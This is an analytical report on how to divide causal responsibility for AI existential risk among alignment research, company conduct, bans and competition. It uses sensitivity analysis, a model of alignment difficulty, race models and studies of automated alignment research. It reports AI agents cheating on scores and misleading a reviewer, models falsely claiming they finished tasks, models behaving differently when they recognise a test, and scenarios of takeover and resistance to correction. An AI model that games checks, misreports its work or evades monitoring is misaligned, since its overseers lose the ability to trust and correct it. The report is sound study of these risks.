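The geneticist Richard Lewontin made this point about genes and environment in *The analysis of variance and the analysis of causes* (2006, first published in 1974). If two men build a wall by laying bricks, we can count the bricks each man laid. But if one man mixes the mortar and the other lays the bricks, we can't work out who contributed more by comparing the volume of mortar with the volume of bricks.

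*Apportioning causal responsibility* (Sober 2010, a paper from 1988) begins with physicists, who can say whether gravity or electricity contributes more to a particle's acceleration because they can calculate each force separately from its own law. A plant's height is different, because neither its genes nor its environment would produce any height alone. By Northcott's account, Sober concluded that science has no single way of apportioning causal responsibility and that different sciences understand the problem differently. Northcott disagrees, and thinks his own method of comparison with a stated alternative covers both cases. But they agree that genes and environment don't make separate contributions that can be added up. Factors such as testing time and research are more like genes and environment than like the two forces.

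Biologists have often responded by asking how much of the variation in height across many plants is associated with genetic differences, instead of how much of one plant's height is due to its genes. Modellers similarly ask how much of the uncertainty in a forecast comes from each input.

In another invented example, two independent factors are each equally likely to be 0.1 or 0.9, and the risk is their product. The risk is therefore 1 per cent if both are low, 9 per cent if only one is high and 81 per cent if both are high. The average is 25 per cent, and the variance (the average squared distance from that figure) is 0.1056.

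If we learned that one factor was low, the average risk would be 5 per cent, and if it was high, 45 per cent. The variance of those two averages is 0.04, or 38 per cent of the total. The other factor also accounts for 38 per cent. The remaining 24 per cent belongs to neither factor alone, because their combined effect is not the sum of their separate effects. Learning that either factor is high raises the average risk by 20 points, from 25 to 45 per cent. Adding both increases would predict a risk of 65 per cent when both factors are high, but the true figure is 81 per cent.

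These percentages are Sobol indices, which modellers use in sensitivity analysis. *Proportional marginal effects for global sensitivity analysis* (Herin, Il Idrissi and colleagues, 2022) defines the index for a single input X and an output Y as Var(E[Y | X]) / Var(Y). This is the variance of the average output once X is known, divided by the total variance. Each group of inputs also has an index that measures their interaction, which here is the 24 per cent.

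Modellers also use a "total" index, which adds together an input's own share and every interaction it takes part in. In the example, each factor's total index is 62 per cent. As *A simple algorithm for global sensitivity analysis with Shapley effects* (2020) explains, neither the individual shares nor the total indices add up to 100 per cent across the inputs. Here the individual shares add up to 76 per cent because they leave out the interaction, and the total indices add up to 124 per cent because they count it once for each factor.

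### What a share of variance leaves out

Lewontin objected mainly to using such shares as a guide to action. A trait can be entirely heritable in one population, meaning that genetic differences explain all its variation there, and a simple change in the environment may still alter it completely. Otherwise, he noted, inherited disorders of metabolism would be untreatable. Similarly, even if the difficulty of alignment explained nearly all the uncertainty about AI risk, a law might still be the best way to reduce that risk.

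The shares also depend on the range of values in the model. If one of the two factors in the example can be 0.4 or 0.6 instead of 0.1 or 0.9, its share of the variance falls from 38 per cent to about 6 per cent, although its average is the same and the risk is still the product of the two. Lewontin called this kind of analysis local because it describes a particular population at a particular time. A forecast made today is also local, since it reflects what people currently expect governments and companies to do.

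Removing a source of uncertainty can also increase the total uncertainty. If one factor in the original example turned out to be 0.9, the risk would be either 9 or 81 per cent, and its variance would be 23 per cent higher than before. Lewontin described the same effect in genetics, where raising every organism in one environment can increase the total variation if the genetic types differ most in that environment.

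He thought that such shares describe causes reliably only if effects are additive, meaning that a change in one factor has the same effect at every level of the other. He saw little reason to expect this. His example was older measurements of how well fruit-fly larvae survived at three temperatures. Survival varied with temperature for most genetic types, and a type that survived better than another at one temperature could do worse at a different one.

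Delaying AI might have a similarly mixed effect. It could help a great deal if safety researchers used the time well. If they did not, it might even do harm, since an AI built later might be harder to contain, as Barrett and Baum note.

Lewontin suggested that geneticists stop looking for better ways to estimate these quantities. That seems too strong for forecasting, where knowing the share of uncertainty a factor accounts for helps people decide what to study. Analysts refine these decisions by calculating the value of information. But a ranking of factors to study may differ from a ranking of factors to try to change, so one shouldn't be used for the other without checking.

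### Dividing the shared part

Some analysts want shares that add up to 100 per cent, so they need a rule for dividing the part that belongs to no single factor. They usually choose the Shapley value, which comes from cooperative game theory. To calculate it, they introduce the factors one at a time and record how much each one adds. They repeat this for every possible order and average the results for each factor.

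The ban and alignment can come in only two orders. If the ban comes first, it lowers the risk by 10.8 points and alignment then lowers it by another 4.3. If alignment comes first, it lowers the risk by 8.6 points and the ban by another 6.5. The averages are 8.6 points for the ban and 6.5 for alignment, which add up to the full 15.1. For the two factors that multiply, the rule divides the shared 24 per cent of the variance equally, so each factor gets 50 per cent. Modellers call shares of variance calculated this way Shapley effects.

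Herin and colleagues list four conditions that only the Shapley value satisfies. The shares must add up to the total. Players who add the same amount to every team must get the same share, and a player who never adds anything must get nothing. If two games are combined, each player's share must be the sum of their shares in the separate games. *A new paradigm for global sensitivity analysis* (2024) therefore calls a Shapley effect an input's "fair contribution" only for those who accept such conditions.

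The rule also gives every order the same weight. Lloyd Shapley, who devised it, said it was based on "either ignorance or disregard of the social organization of the players" (quoted in Herin and colleagues). This may suit people dividing a profit, but people choosing an AI policy usually know something about the order. If governments had already secured the ban, improving alignment would lower the risk by 4.3 points, and its Shapley value of 6.5 would be irrelevant to the decision.

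Sobol indices and Shapley effects also differ in what they assume about the inputs. Sobol indices divide the variance cleanly only if the inputs are independent. *Developments and applications of Shapley effects to reliability-oriented sensitivity analysis* (2021) notes that they otherwise can't be interpreted as individual and interaction effects. The main attraction of Shapley effects is that they still add up to 100 per cent when inputs are correlated, but they can then assign a share of the variance to an input that has no effect on the output.

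Suppose the risk depends only on how much companies spend on security, and that the length of their published safety policies tends to rise and fall with that spending but has no effect of its own. Suppose policy length alone would still explain 80 per cent of the variance in the risk. It then adds 80 points if it comes first and nothing if it comes second. Shapley effects average the two orders, so policy length gets 40 per cent and spending gets 60 per cent. The condition about players who add nothing doesn't exclude policy length, because knowing it helps to predict the risk. Statisticians call this problem "Shapley's joke". Herin and colleagues propose proportional rather than equal division, which would give policy length a share of zero because it adds nothing once the spending is known.

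This matters for AI because the factors that affect its risk are probably correlated. A careful company, for example, may test for longer, guard its models better and pay for more safety research. *High-dimensional reliability-oriented Shapley effects estimation* (2026) lists as a limitation that Shapley effects can't distinguish interacting inputs from merely correlated ones. Someone who found that company conduct had the largest Shapley effect would still need to know how much of that effect came from the conduct itself and how much from conditions that tend to accompany good conduct.

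### Counting the same effect twice

It is easy to count the same benefit more than once when one factor acts through another. In the earlier example of the company that cut its testing short, keeping to the full eight weeks lowered the risk from 1 per cent to 0.4 per cent. Suppose the company does so because a new law requires it, and a test designed by outside researchers then reveals the fault. The government, the company and the researchers could each claim the reduction of 0.6 percentage points, but their claims would add up to 1.8 points, which is more than the original risk of 1 per cent.

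Each of the three claims correctly describes what would have happened without that contribution, but it is a mistake to add them together. An analyst can credit the law with its whole effect, including what it achieves through longer testing, or treat testing time as the factor and the law as one way of changing it. Including both in the same total counts the benefit of longer testing twice.

Holding the other factors fixed can cause the opposite mistake. If the law works only by lengthening tests, and the analyst holds their length constant, the law appears to do nothing. With this method, factors that act early in a chain, such as laws and competitive pressure, will tend to look weak, while later ones, such as the final decision to release a model, will look strong.

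Lewontin gives the example of a gene that affects skin pigment. If employers discriminate by skin colour, people with the gene may earn less, and economic success would then appear heritable in an analysis of variance. The gene is part of the causal chain, but anyone who concluded that people could do nothing about the low income would have missed the discrimination.

Knock-on effects can also be harmful. For example, preventing small accidents can make a ban less likely. In Cappelen and colleagues' "Crucial Scenario", a safety technology saves a small city from an AI system in 2030, development continues, and a more powerful system destroys humanity in 2040.

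The four-layer model can show how large this side effect would have to be to increase the total risk. On the alignment fan's figures, if better monitoring raises oversight's chance of success from 40 to 50 per cent, the total risk still falls unless the chance of a ban drops from 20 per cent to below 4 per cent. On the cultural plateau fan's figures, if oversight's chance rises from 10 to 20 per cent, the total risk increases if the chance of a ban drops from 30 per cent to below about 21 per cent. The worry is much more serious for people who already expect survival to depend mostly on a ban. Others would need evidence that preventing accidents almost eliminates the chance of a ban, which a hypothetical scenario can't provide.

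### When there would be a single main factor

In the four-layer model, if the layers don't affect each other, the factor with the largest effect over its attainable range is the layer whose chance of failure people can cut by the largest proportion. Raising a ban's chance of success from 20 to 60 per cent cuts its chance of failure from 80 to 40 per cent, which halves the total risk. Raising alignment's chance of success from 50 to 70 per cent cuts its chance of failure from 50 to 30 per cent, which reduces the total risk by only 40 per cent.

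This comparison doesn't depend on the chances given to the other two layers. People who disagree about whether oversight will work would still rank the ban above alignment if they accepted the same two ranges. For alignment to rank equally, research would have to be capable of raising its chance of success to 75 per cent. The two sides therefore disagree about the fairly precise question of how far a determined effort could move each factor from where it is now.

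The factor that wins this test would be the main one for practical purposes only if it met four further conditions. Its lead would have to be large enough to hold under reasonable disagreement about the ranges, which a lead of 0.5 to 0.6 might not. Changing it would have to do little damage to the other factors. The benefit would still have to be attributable to it after the analyst removed any double counting. Finally, the factor would have to affect most of the total risk. If misaligned AI accounted for half the risk, halving the risk from misaligned AI would lower the total by only a quarter, and work on misuse might achieve more.

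The ranking also depends on who is receiving the advice. A factor could be the most important for humanity as a whole but a poor choice for a university or ministry that cannot influence it. Everyone would have the same main factor only if it offered the best return to nearly every actor, or if actors could pass money and influence to whoever could use them best.

The ranking would be clearest if people could affect only one factor. If no ban could last and nobody could reliably detect and disable a system much more capable than its overseers, alignment would be the main factor people could affect, whether we measured marginal effect, attainable range or return on effort. Someone who believed that a ban could last, but that alignment was unattainable in the time available, could make an equally good case for the ban.

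## Researchers: whether alignment can be solved in time

People who put technical research first usually argue that the difficulty of alignment determines how much other people's caution can achieve. If researchers found a cheap and reliable way to align AI systems, even a careless company could use it, so carelessness would do less harm. If alignment were impossible, a company could test its system for a year, follow every safety rule and still lose control of it, so the only protection would be not to build it.

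The argument fits loss of control better than misuse, since a system that reliably obeys its users also obeys malicious ones. Some critics reject alignment as a goal partly for that reason. Even for loss of control, the argument establishes only that the difficulty of alignment matters, and people can't change how difficult it is. Research is the main factor only if more of it has a good chance of making alignment succeed where it would otherwise fail, before someone builds a system too powerful to correct.

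### A problem of unknown size

Suppose solving alignment takes a fixed but unknown amount of effort, and anything less fails. Researchers are on course to put in 5 units before the deadline, and a large increase in funding would raise this to 10. The requirement is 1, 10 or 1,000 units, and Asha and Ben assign different probabilities to these possibilities.

| Effort required | Result with 5 units | Result with 10 units | Asha's probability | Ben's probability |
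|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Success | Success | 30% | 60% |
| 10 | Failure | Success | 40% | 5% |
| 1,000 | Failure | Failure | 30% | 35% |

Doubling the effort changes the result only if the requirement is 10. It raises the chance of success from 30 to 70 per cent by Asha's estimates, and from 60 to 65 per cent by Ben's. Ben is more optimistic about current plans, and they nearly agree on the chance that the problem is hopeless, but Asha's gain of 40 percentage points gives her eight times as much reason to fund the research as Ben's gain of 5.

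The gain from more effort is the probability that the problem requires more than the present effort but no more than the new level. If F(x) is the probability that x units of effort would be enough, the gain from doubling effort from 5 units to 10 is F(10) − F(5). This gain can be small even if people are very unsure how hard the problem is, because most of their uncertainty may be about whether it is easy or hopeless.

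Someone with no idea how much research alignment requires might consider every doubling between 1 and 1,000 units equally likely to contain the true amount. That range has about ten doublings, so each adds about 10 percentage points to the chance of success. Going from 5 to 10 units takes 5 more units, while going from 250 to 500 takes 250 more for the same gain. On these assumptions, each extra unit of research improves the chance of success most while the field is small.

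These are gains in the chance of solving alignment, which lowers existential risk only if the other three layers of the four-layer model would all fail. In the alignment fan's figures, the chance of that is 43 per cent, so Asha's 40 points would lower the risk by about 17 points and Ben's 5 points by about 2.

If time and people are interchangeable, the deadline matters as much as the number of researchers, because doubling either one has the same effect. If AI development became twice as fast and alignment research did not, 10 units of effort would shrink to 5, and Asha would lose all 40 points. The effort required may also change, since a method that works on today's systems may fail on more capable ones.

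### Anthropic's three scenarios

The example's three requirements correspond roughly to three scenarios in Anthropic's *Core views on AI safety* (2023), an early statement of the company's strategy. In the optimistic scenario, techniques that existed in 2023 are largely sufficient for alignment, including reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a model on people's judgements of its answers. In the intermediate scenario, catastrophe is plausible, but a substantial scientific and engineering effort can prevent it. In the pessimistic scenario, people cannot control a system much more capable than themselves, so they should not build one.

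Anthropic expected safety research to have the largest effect in the intermediate scenario, as the difficulty model also implies. But that scenario covers a wide range of difficulty. At the easier end, Anthropic thought that researchers could make progress by refining existing training methods. At the harder end, success might depend on mechanistic interpretability, the attempt to work out what computations a model performs internally. Doubling the research effort might therefore be enough at the easier end but fall far short at the harder one.

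Some people have strong reasons to expect alignment to require a great deal of effort. *The Economics of p(doom)* (Growiec and Prettner, 2026) gives six. An intelligent system need not have good goals. Almost any open-ended goal gives a system reasons to protect itself and acquire resources. People cannot state exactly what they value, and any measure they use instead becomes unreliable once a powerful system optimises it. Training can also produce goals that the developers did not specify. There may be no second attempt, because a system that has taken control will not let people reprogram it. Finally, commercial rivalry leaves little time, but this affects the effort available more than the effort required, so people could change it.

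Growiec and Prettner also ask whether a system would remain aligned. They define alignment more broadly than this report does, as having goals compatible with humanity's long-term flourishing, and they call a system corrigible if its goals can adapt to new information without becoming corrupted. In their model, the risk is p₁p₂p₃ + p₁p₂(1 − p₃)p₄, where p₁ is the chance that AI able to do all economically valuable work arrives, p₂ the chance that it then takes over, p₃ the chance that it is misaligned from the start, and p₄ the chance that an initially aligned system is not corrigible. If all four are 50 per cent, the risk is about 19 per cent. If research made initial alignment certain but changed nothing else, the risk would fall by only a third, to 12.5 per cent.

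Research can be useful even in the pessimistic scenario, because it may reveal that alignment is out of reach. Anthropic said that it would then sound the alarm so that institutions could prevent the development of dangerous AI. Suppose that clear evidence that alignment requires 1,000 units would raise the chance of a lasting ban from 20 to 60 per cent, and that only a ban could then save humanity. Ben thinks there is a 35 per cent chance that alignment requires that much, so research that was certain to reveal this would raise humanity's chance of survival by 14 percentage points. Even before allowing for the other layers of protection, this is almost three times what he expects from doubling the effort to solve alignment. The benefit would also depend on governments, and would be zero if they ignored the evidence.

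Such evidence may be hard to get. Anthropic warned that the most pessimistic scenarios might look like optimistic ones until very powerful systems exist. Suppose researchers have a 90 per cent chance of fixing the faults of current models if the requirement is 1 or 10 units, and a 60 per cent chance if it is 1,000. Seeing them succeed should lower Asha's probability of the hopeless case from 30 to 22 per cent. If success is equally likely in all three cases, her probability should stay at 30 per cent.

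### What automated researchers have achieved

Much of the new evidence comes from attempts to have AI systems do alignment research. Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026), in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, built research agents from Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4.8 and had them work on ten known faults, including deception, sycophancy (agreeing with a user's false belief) and compliance with disguised harmful requests. Five agents worked on each fault in parallel for up to 48 hours. Each agent read the literature, proposed a training method, used it to train a small model for about 30 minutes on one processor, saw the score and tried again. The agents could not copy good behaviour from a stronger model.

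The score was the percentage of a model's original shortfall from perfect performance that training removed. If training raised a model's honesty from 60 per cent of the time to 90 per cent, the score was 75 per cent. Chen and colleagues used three to five benchmarks for each fault and combined the scores as a geometric mean, which penalises uneven progress. Scores of 80 per cent on one benchmark and 20 per cent on another give 40 per cent overall, and a zero on any benchmark makes the overall score zero.

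The agents found useful methods for all ten faults. Anthropic's *Automated researchers mitigate alignment failures*, a summary of the study, reports that these methods closed between 26 and 96 per cent of the gap. The best methods also worked on a benchmark the agents had never seen and on models up to 4.7 times as large. They reduced the faults in almost all the simulated conversations run with Petri, an automated auditing tool. When agents optimised for a single benchmark, their results did not carry over in this way.

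Chen and colleagues also asked 28 experienced safety researchers for ideas, giving each up to eight hours. The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven faults the researchers addressed, after 6.4 hours on average. The comparison favored the agents, because they could test and revise roughly 150 methods per fault while the humans could not revise theirs. Starting the agents from human ideas did not improve their results, but the agents with and without those ideas had read the same human literature.

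An agent cost about $4 an hour to run, not counting the computing needed for training, while the researchers earned $150 an hour. If an agent's hour were worth as much as a person's across the whole alignment problem, the same money would buy more than 37 times as much effort. Asha's 5 units would become nearly 190, far more than the intermediate case requires but still too little for the hopeless case. So far the evidence supports treating the hours as equal only for faults that researchers already know how to measure.

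Another experiment was closer to how companies may use such agents in future, because a weaker model helped to align a stronger one. Chen and colleagues gave Claude Sonnet 5 an early version of Opus 4.8 that had not received most of its alignment training. Within about 60 hours, Sonnet 5 had raised the early version's alignment score to 65 per cent, using only about 2,400 training examples. The released model scored 72 per cent. But the early version had already received some alignment-relevant training, the score covered only the ten faults, and nobody checked whether the improvement would survive extensive further training on other tasks. The two models were also close in capability, scoring 156 and 158 on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many benchmarks.

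A good score can mislead if a model recognises tests and behaves differently outside them. Chen and colleagues therefore rejected methods that made Opus 4.8 more likely to recognise a test. This prevents one kind of false improvement, but a much more capable model might still notice tests that today's models miss.

A monitor reviewed 1,601 attempts by the agents and found cheating in 39 (2.4 per cent). In 26 cases an agent resubmitted the same method hoping for a luckier score, in ten it used training data that imitated a benchmark, and in eight it tried to mislead the reviewer who approved the method. Some cases fell into more than one category. Chen and colleagues excluded all 39 from their results. The monitor relied partly on the agents' written reasoning. Cheating still tends to be visible there, but Anthropic cautions that this may not be true of future models.

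### When nobody can check the answer

*Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026), a paper from the UK's AI Security Institute, accepts that agents can do a great deal of measurable work but doubts that this is enough to show that a much more capable system is safe. Someone must also judge how well the tests predict behaviour outside the tests, and how to combine many uncertain results into one estimate of the risk. The paper calls these tasks "fuzzy" because they lack clear criteria for success, and argues that human judgement of them is systematically flawed.

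Their concern applies even if no agent sabotages the research. The errors that remain after training on human approval are mainly those that people are least likely to notice. Agents also make mistakes that no human reviewer would think to look for. For example, an agent might name a file "scheming_test.py" and so reveal to the model being tested that the test is for hidden goals. And if all the agents are copies of one model, they may miss the same problem in a thousand experiments.

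AI models already misreport their work when a task is too hard. Bowkis and colleagues cite company tests in which Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat on 45 per cent of impossible coding tasks and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 falsely claimed to have completed a task in 29 per cent of samples. People can catch such errors fairly easily today by checking whether the code works. It is much harder to check a claim that a future system has no dangerous goals.

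Scientists in other fields also make errors of judgement, and later experiments usually correct them. Nineteenth-century physicists believed that light travelled through an invisible "aether" until experiments and relativity led them to abandon the idea. Alignment researchers may not get the chance to correct a mistake, because it might become clear only after a dangerous system is released.

This matters most for plans in which each generation of AI helps researchers to align the next. If each generation's safety assessment had an independent 5 per cent chance of a serious undetected error, the chance of at least one such error over ten generations would be about 40 per cent. A false assessment would encourage people to go ahead, without the warning that a failed research programme would give them.

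The difficulty model needs to change to reflect this. If success requires both measurable research and sound judgement, multiplying measurable research by 37 achieves nothing once judgement is the bottleneck. Anthropic reached a similar conclusion from an earlier experiment, in which agents looked for ways to use weak models to supervise stronger ones. It found that automated research is already practical where researchers can grade the outcome, and that the main bottleneck is designing good evaluations.

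*Can we safely automate alignment research* argues more hopefully that agents can also work on the bottleneck itself. They could test methods for supervising advanced systems, study how training carries over to new situations, and look for better ways to detect hidden goals. This is a good reason to expect some progress on fuzzy tasks, but the difficulty remains because people still have to decide when to trust the improved methods. Bowkis and colleagues add that existing proposals for supervising advanced AI have no good way to combine pieces of evidence that may share an error.

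Three case studies from Arcadia Impact suggest that the problem arises well before superintelligence. *Automated alignment runs are hard to study* reports that each automated run produced a couple of hundred code submissions full of jargon, and that researchers who looked through them often came away with biased or incorrect impressions. The agents also often misunderstood what the task was meant to achieve when pursuing a numerical score. Three cases from one organisation cannot establish how common these problems are, but they suggest that automated research may still need a lot of human attention.

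### Safety ratings for the newest models

Companies publish system cards, which report the tests they ran before releasing a model. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5, published in September, rates the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment as low, but the detailed results are mixed. Opus 5.5 did about as well as its predecessor, or better, on every test of resistance to malicious instructions hidden in the material it reads. It handled long conversations about biological weapons better and those about surveillance and influence operations worse. In tests without the usual extra safeguards, it refused malicious computer-security requests less often than any other model Anthropic evaluated. Some of these results concern misuse, but they show why one improving score is a poor measure of overall progress on safety.

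Anthropic also rates the misalignment risk of a later model, Mythos 5.2, as low. In *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, the blogger Mowshowitz (thezvi) tentatively agrees. But he complains that the company gathers a lot of data and then decides by "vibes" whether a model has crossed a risk threshold, although he thinks most of the decisions are good. A low rating applies to one model with its present abilities, so it is weak evidence about how much effort it would take to align a system that could outwit its evaluators.

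Mowshowitz objects more strongly to Anthropic's judgement about how much its models speed up AI development. The September system card reported that AI had not caused a sustained doubling of the pace. He cites a later estimate by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, that AI was making research and development at Anthropic about 1.9 times as fast, and possibly up to three times. That estimate is for an internal model more advanced than Mythos 5.2, so it does not directly contradict Anthropic's rating of Mythos 5.2.

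If AI capabilities advanced 1.9 times as fast and alignment research did not speed up, researchers who would have put in 10 units of effort before the deadline would have time for only 5.3. AI agents would speed up alignment research too, but perhaps by less. Chen and colleagues expect harder faults to appear only when an agent works for days, so each experiment would take longer and researchers could try fewer ideas. They think alignment may therefore improve more slowly than capabilities, for which feedback is easier to get.

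### Adoption and faster capabilities

The companies that build dangerous systems also have to use the solution. If Asha's extra research raised the chance of finding a method by 40 percentage points, but developers had a 50 per cent chance of adopting it, the chance of a method being both found and adopted would rise by 20 points. Adoption may need to be almost universal if any one developer could cause a catastrophe. If 20 developers each had an independent 95 per cent chance of using the method, the chance that all of them would use it is 36 per cent.

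Those who put research first can reply that companies are more likely to adopt a method that is cheap and improves their products, and that researchers can aim for such methods. Reinforcement learning from human feedback, for example, made models more useful as well as better behaved. Anthropic argued that demonstrating such benefits might encourage developers to invest more in safety. It also conceded that research alone was not enough, and that organisations had to learn how to put the results into practice quickly. The reply is convincing for methods that customers value, but less so for a safeguard that delays a release to prevent a failure no customer has seen. Whether companies adopt that kind of safeguard depends on how they behave under competition.

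Useful alignment methods can also speed up the development of dangerous systems. People in AI safety have long debated whether reinforcement learning from human feedback was safety research, since it also had commercial value. Anthropic said it was, because later safety methods built on it. The company also argued that researchers need the most capable models, since some dangers may appear only in systems close to human ability and some safety methods work only on large models. To limit the harm, it generally did not publish its work on capabilities, and it used the first version of Claude, trained in 2022, for safety research before offering Claude to the public.

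The difficulty model can help weigh this trade-off. Suppose researchers would produce 1 unit of effort a year for ten years. A project that raises their output by 50 per cent but brings dangerous AI forward by a third leaves the total unchanged at 10 units. If it brings the deadline forward by only one year, the total rises to 13.5. Advocates of faster progress can also point out that new technology may provide protection, and *Some economics of artificial superintelligence (2025)* describes an economic argument that accelerating technology can bring safety sooner. Whether it does depends on whether the protection arrives before the dangerous technology.

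### Whether society spends too little

Growiec and Prettner conclude that humanity spends far too little on AI safety and alignment research. In their model, a benevolent planner makes decisions for everyone. Without an AI takeover, consumption grows by 1.75 per cent a year and AI poses no existential risk. After a takeover by an aligned and corrigible AI, growth rises to 30 per cent a year in their main example. After a takeover by a misaligned AI, everyone dies at once. The planner gives extinction a value of zero and discounts future welfare by 3 per cent a year.

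The planner's choice depends mainly on how quickly the welfare gained from extra consumption shrinks as people get richer. Growiec and Prettner measure welfare as (C^(1−θ) − 1)/(1 − θ), where C is consumption and θ is the degree of risk aversion. If θ is greater than 1, welfare can never exceed 1/(θ − 1). At θ = 1.5, which they consider realistic, a future with 30 per cent growth is worth only 0.28 per cent more than one with ordinary growth, so the planner will accept at most a 0.28 per cent chance of immediate extinction to get it. At θ = 1, welfare is the logarithm of consumption and has no upper limit. The fast-growing future is then worth 83 per cent more, and the planner will accept a risk of up to 45 per cent.

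Growiec and Prettner estimate how much consumption the planner would give up every year, forever, to remove the risk if nobody could stop AI development. They use θ = 1, which makes the planner less willing to pay. Even so, the planner would give up 87.5 per cent of consumption to remove a 10 per cent chance of immediate extinction. The figure would be about 25 per cent if there were only a 1 per cent chance of initial misalignment and a 1 per cent chance that an aligned system would prove uncorrectable and cause extinction 50 years later. *Some economics of artificial superintelligence* cites a much lower estimate by Jones, who found that it would be worthwhile to spend at least 1 per cent of GDP a year to avert catastrophic AI risk. Growiec and Prettner cite an estimate that the world spent about $50 million on reducing that risk in 2020. That figure is old, but spending would have had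 to rise more than ten-thousandfold to reach 1 per cent of world GDP.

The figures of 87.5 and 25 per cent are what it would be worth paying to remove the risk completely. They do not measure how much risk a given amount of research would remove, which depends on how hard alignment is. But spending more is justified even if we are quite pessimistic about that. On the same assumptions, giving up 1 per cent of consumption every year would be worthwhile if it had even a 0.5 per cent chance of removing the 10 per cent risk. Ben, who expects only a 5-point gain from doubling research, should still support doubling it if that cost 1 per cent of consumption a year.

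Growiec and Prettner warn that their formula, which is based on how individuals spread their consumption over time, may not describe how humanity should treat the risk of extinction. The model also leaves out misuse, which would add to the risk. Their conclusion that society should spend much more to reduce AI risk seems robust to modest changes in the model's assumptions, but it doesn't show that alignment research is the best use of the money. At the level of risk aversion they consider realistic, the model's planner would develop such AI only if it were almost completely safe. The model would therefore support spending on a ban as well as on research, if a ban could last.

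## Developers: company choices under competition

A new alignment method lowers the risk only if frontier developers use it. These companies choose what to train and which behaviour to reward. They decide how long to test a model, whether to stop a test that goes wrong, how well to guard the model against theft, whether their own staff and AI agents may use it before its release, and whether to release it. They also decide how much money, computing and talent to devote to safety.

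Few people decide how AI companies act, and they can decide quickly, which is a good reason to think that company conduct matters most. A chief executive can postpone a training run in an afternoon, while a law may take years. The usual objection is that competition limits what executives can choose, because a company that spends five more weeks on testing may lose its customers to one that doesn't. If competition leaves only one viable choice, more conscientious executives would make the same choice, and it would be more useful to change the competition than the executives.

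### A race in which safety costs speed

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) turns this objection into a mathematical model. Several teams race to build the first very powerful AI. Each team has a capability c and chooses a safety level s, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is c − s, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's AI then works with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s.

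A team's payoff is 1 if its own AI works, 1 − e if a rival's AI works, and 0 if anyone's AI causes a disaster, where e is the enmity between the teams. A team doesn't mind who wins if enmity is 0, and considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster if enmity is 1. Armstrong and colleagues look for a Nash equilibrium, a set of choices in which no team could gain by changing only its own choice.

In the simplest case, two teams know each other's capabilities. Suppose the leader is ahead by Δ and chooses safety s. The follower can overtake only by cutting its own safety to just below s − Δ, which gives it roughly an s − Δ chance of a payoff of 1. If it lets the leader win, it has an s chance of a payoff of 1 − e, where e is the enmity between the teams. Overtaking is therefore worthwhile if s − Δ > s(1 − e), or s > Δ/e. The leader wants to be as safe as it can without losing, so it chooses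 s = Δ/e, or complete safety if Δ ≥ e. Armstrong and colleagues give the same result.

With a lead of 0.2 and an enmity of 1, the leader chooses a safety level of 0.2, and the chance of disaster is 80 per cent. If the enmity is only 0.4, the same lead allows a safety level of 0.5. The follower would then have to cut its own safety to 0.3 to win. It would gain nothing by doing so, because a 30 per cent chance of the full payoff is worth the same as the 50 per cent chance of a 0.6 payoff it has if the leader wins.

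To cover more teams and other states of knowledge, Armstrong and colleagues draw each team's capability at random between 0 and a maximum, µ. A large µ means that skill matters more than risk-taking. If µ is close to 0, the only equilibrium is for nobody to take any precautions. Setting µ to 1 in their formulas gives these chances of disaster:

| | Teams know nobody's capability | Teams know only their own | Teams know everyone's |
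|---|---|---|---|
| Two teams, enmity 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| Five teams, enmity 1 | 80% | 83% | 83% |
| Two teams, enmity 0.5 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| Five teams, enmity 0.5 | 60% | 72% | 67% |

More teams and more enmity both raise the risk. The simplest case is when teams know nothing about anyone's capability. A team that cuts its safety slightly gains a slightly better chance of beating its rivals, which is worth more to it the greater the enmity. The cut also makes its AI more dangerous, but that matters only if the team wins. Its chance of winning among n teams is 1/n, so each team has less to lose from cutting safety when there are more teams. The two effects balance at a safety level of s = µ/(en), or at complete safety (s = 1) if that is more than 1.

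Surprisingly, the race is safest when teams don't know how they compare with one another. A team without that knowledge has to choose one safety level for every situation, while a leader that knows a rival is close behind will cut its precautions to stay ahead. Adding teams usually raises the risk, but it can do the opposite if teams know only their own capability and µ is large, because then only weak teams take chances, and a weak team rarely wins against many rivals.

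In this model, all teams have the same preferences, and the leader's safety depends only on its lead and the enmity between teams. Lowering the risk therefore requires changing the lead or the enmity. Armstrong and colleagues suggest building trust, sharing technology and merging projects. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021) uses the model to analyse another remedy, in which companies promise in advance to share exceptionally large profits. A company that would receive part of a rival's winnings has less reason to fear losing, which amounts to lower enmity.

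### What the race model omits

The result follows from assumptions, some of which don't fit the AI industry well. In an online discussion of the paper, *AI arms race*, readers suggested adding a government regulator to the model and pointed out that developers may need some kinds of safety to make a working product. Competition gives a company no reason to drop those precautions, so the model applies only to other kinds.

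Armstrong and colleagues also assume that a team chooses once and the race then ends. Real companies release new models every few months and can respond to what their rivals do. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two firms that decide how fast to advance under a shared risk of disaster. The firms could race forever if the risk was low but not if it was high, so in this model fear of the disaster can restrain competition.

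Fudenberg and Koh also found that hidden capabilities make a slower pace harder to sustain, which is almost the opposite of what the older model implies about secrecy. Both results make sense. A company that chooses only once may cut corners when it learns a rival is close. But if companies could agree to go slowly for years, each would want to know that the others were doing so. The second situation seems closer to that of 2026. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026) includes the complication that rivals can observe a firm's internal capabilities only after a delay, when it deploys them. OpenAI complained in a statement from 30 November, *People must remain in control of the future*, that it was making important safety decisions without knowing whether other labs had comparable standards.

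The newer work supports the older model on the effect of having more competitors. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* cites a finding by Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues (2026) that splitting an industry among more firms shifts a fixed pool of resources from safety towards speed.

Racing can also do harm that a company's safety level does not capture. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) argues that a race would leave the world less time to work on alignment, take money and people away from safety research, and make it harder for rivals to cooperate on that research. Even a careful winner might then lack an adequate method for aligning its AI.

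Finally, the model assumes that only the AI of the team that wins the race can cause a disaster. That assumption is hard to reconcile with the events of 2026.

### The break-in at Hugging Face

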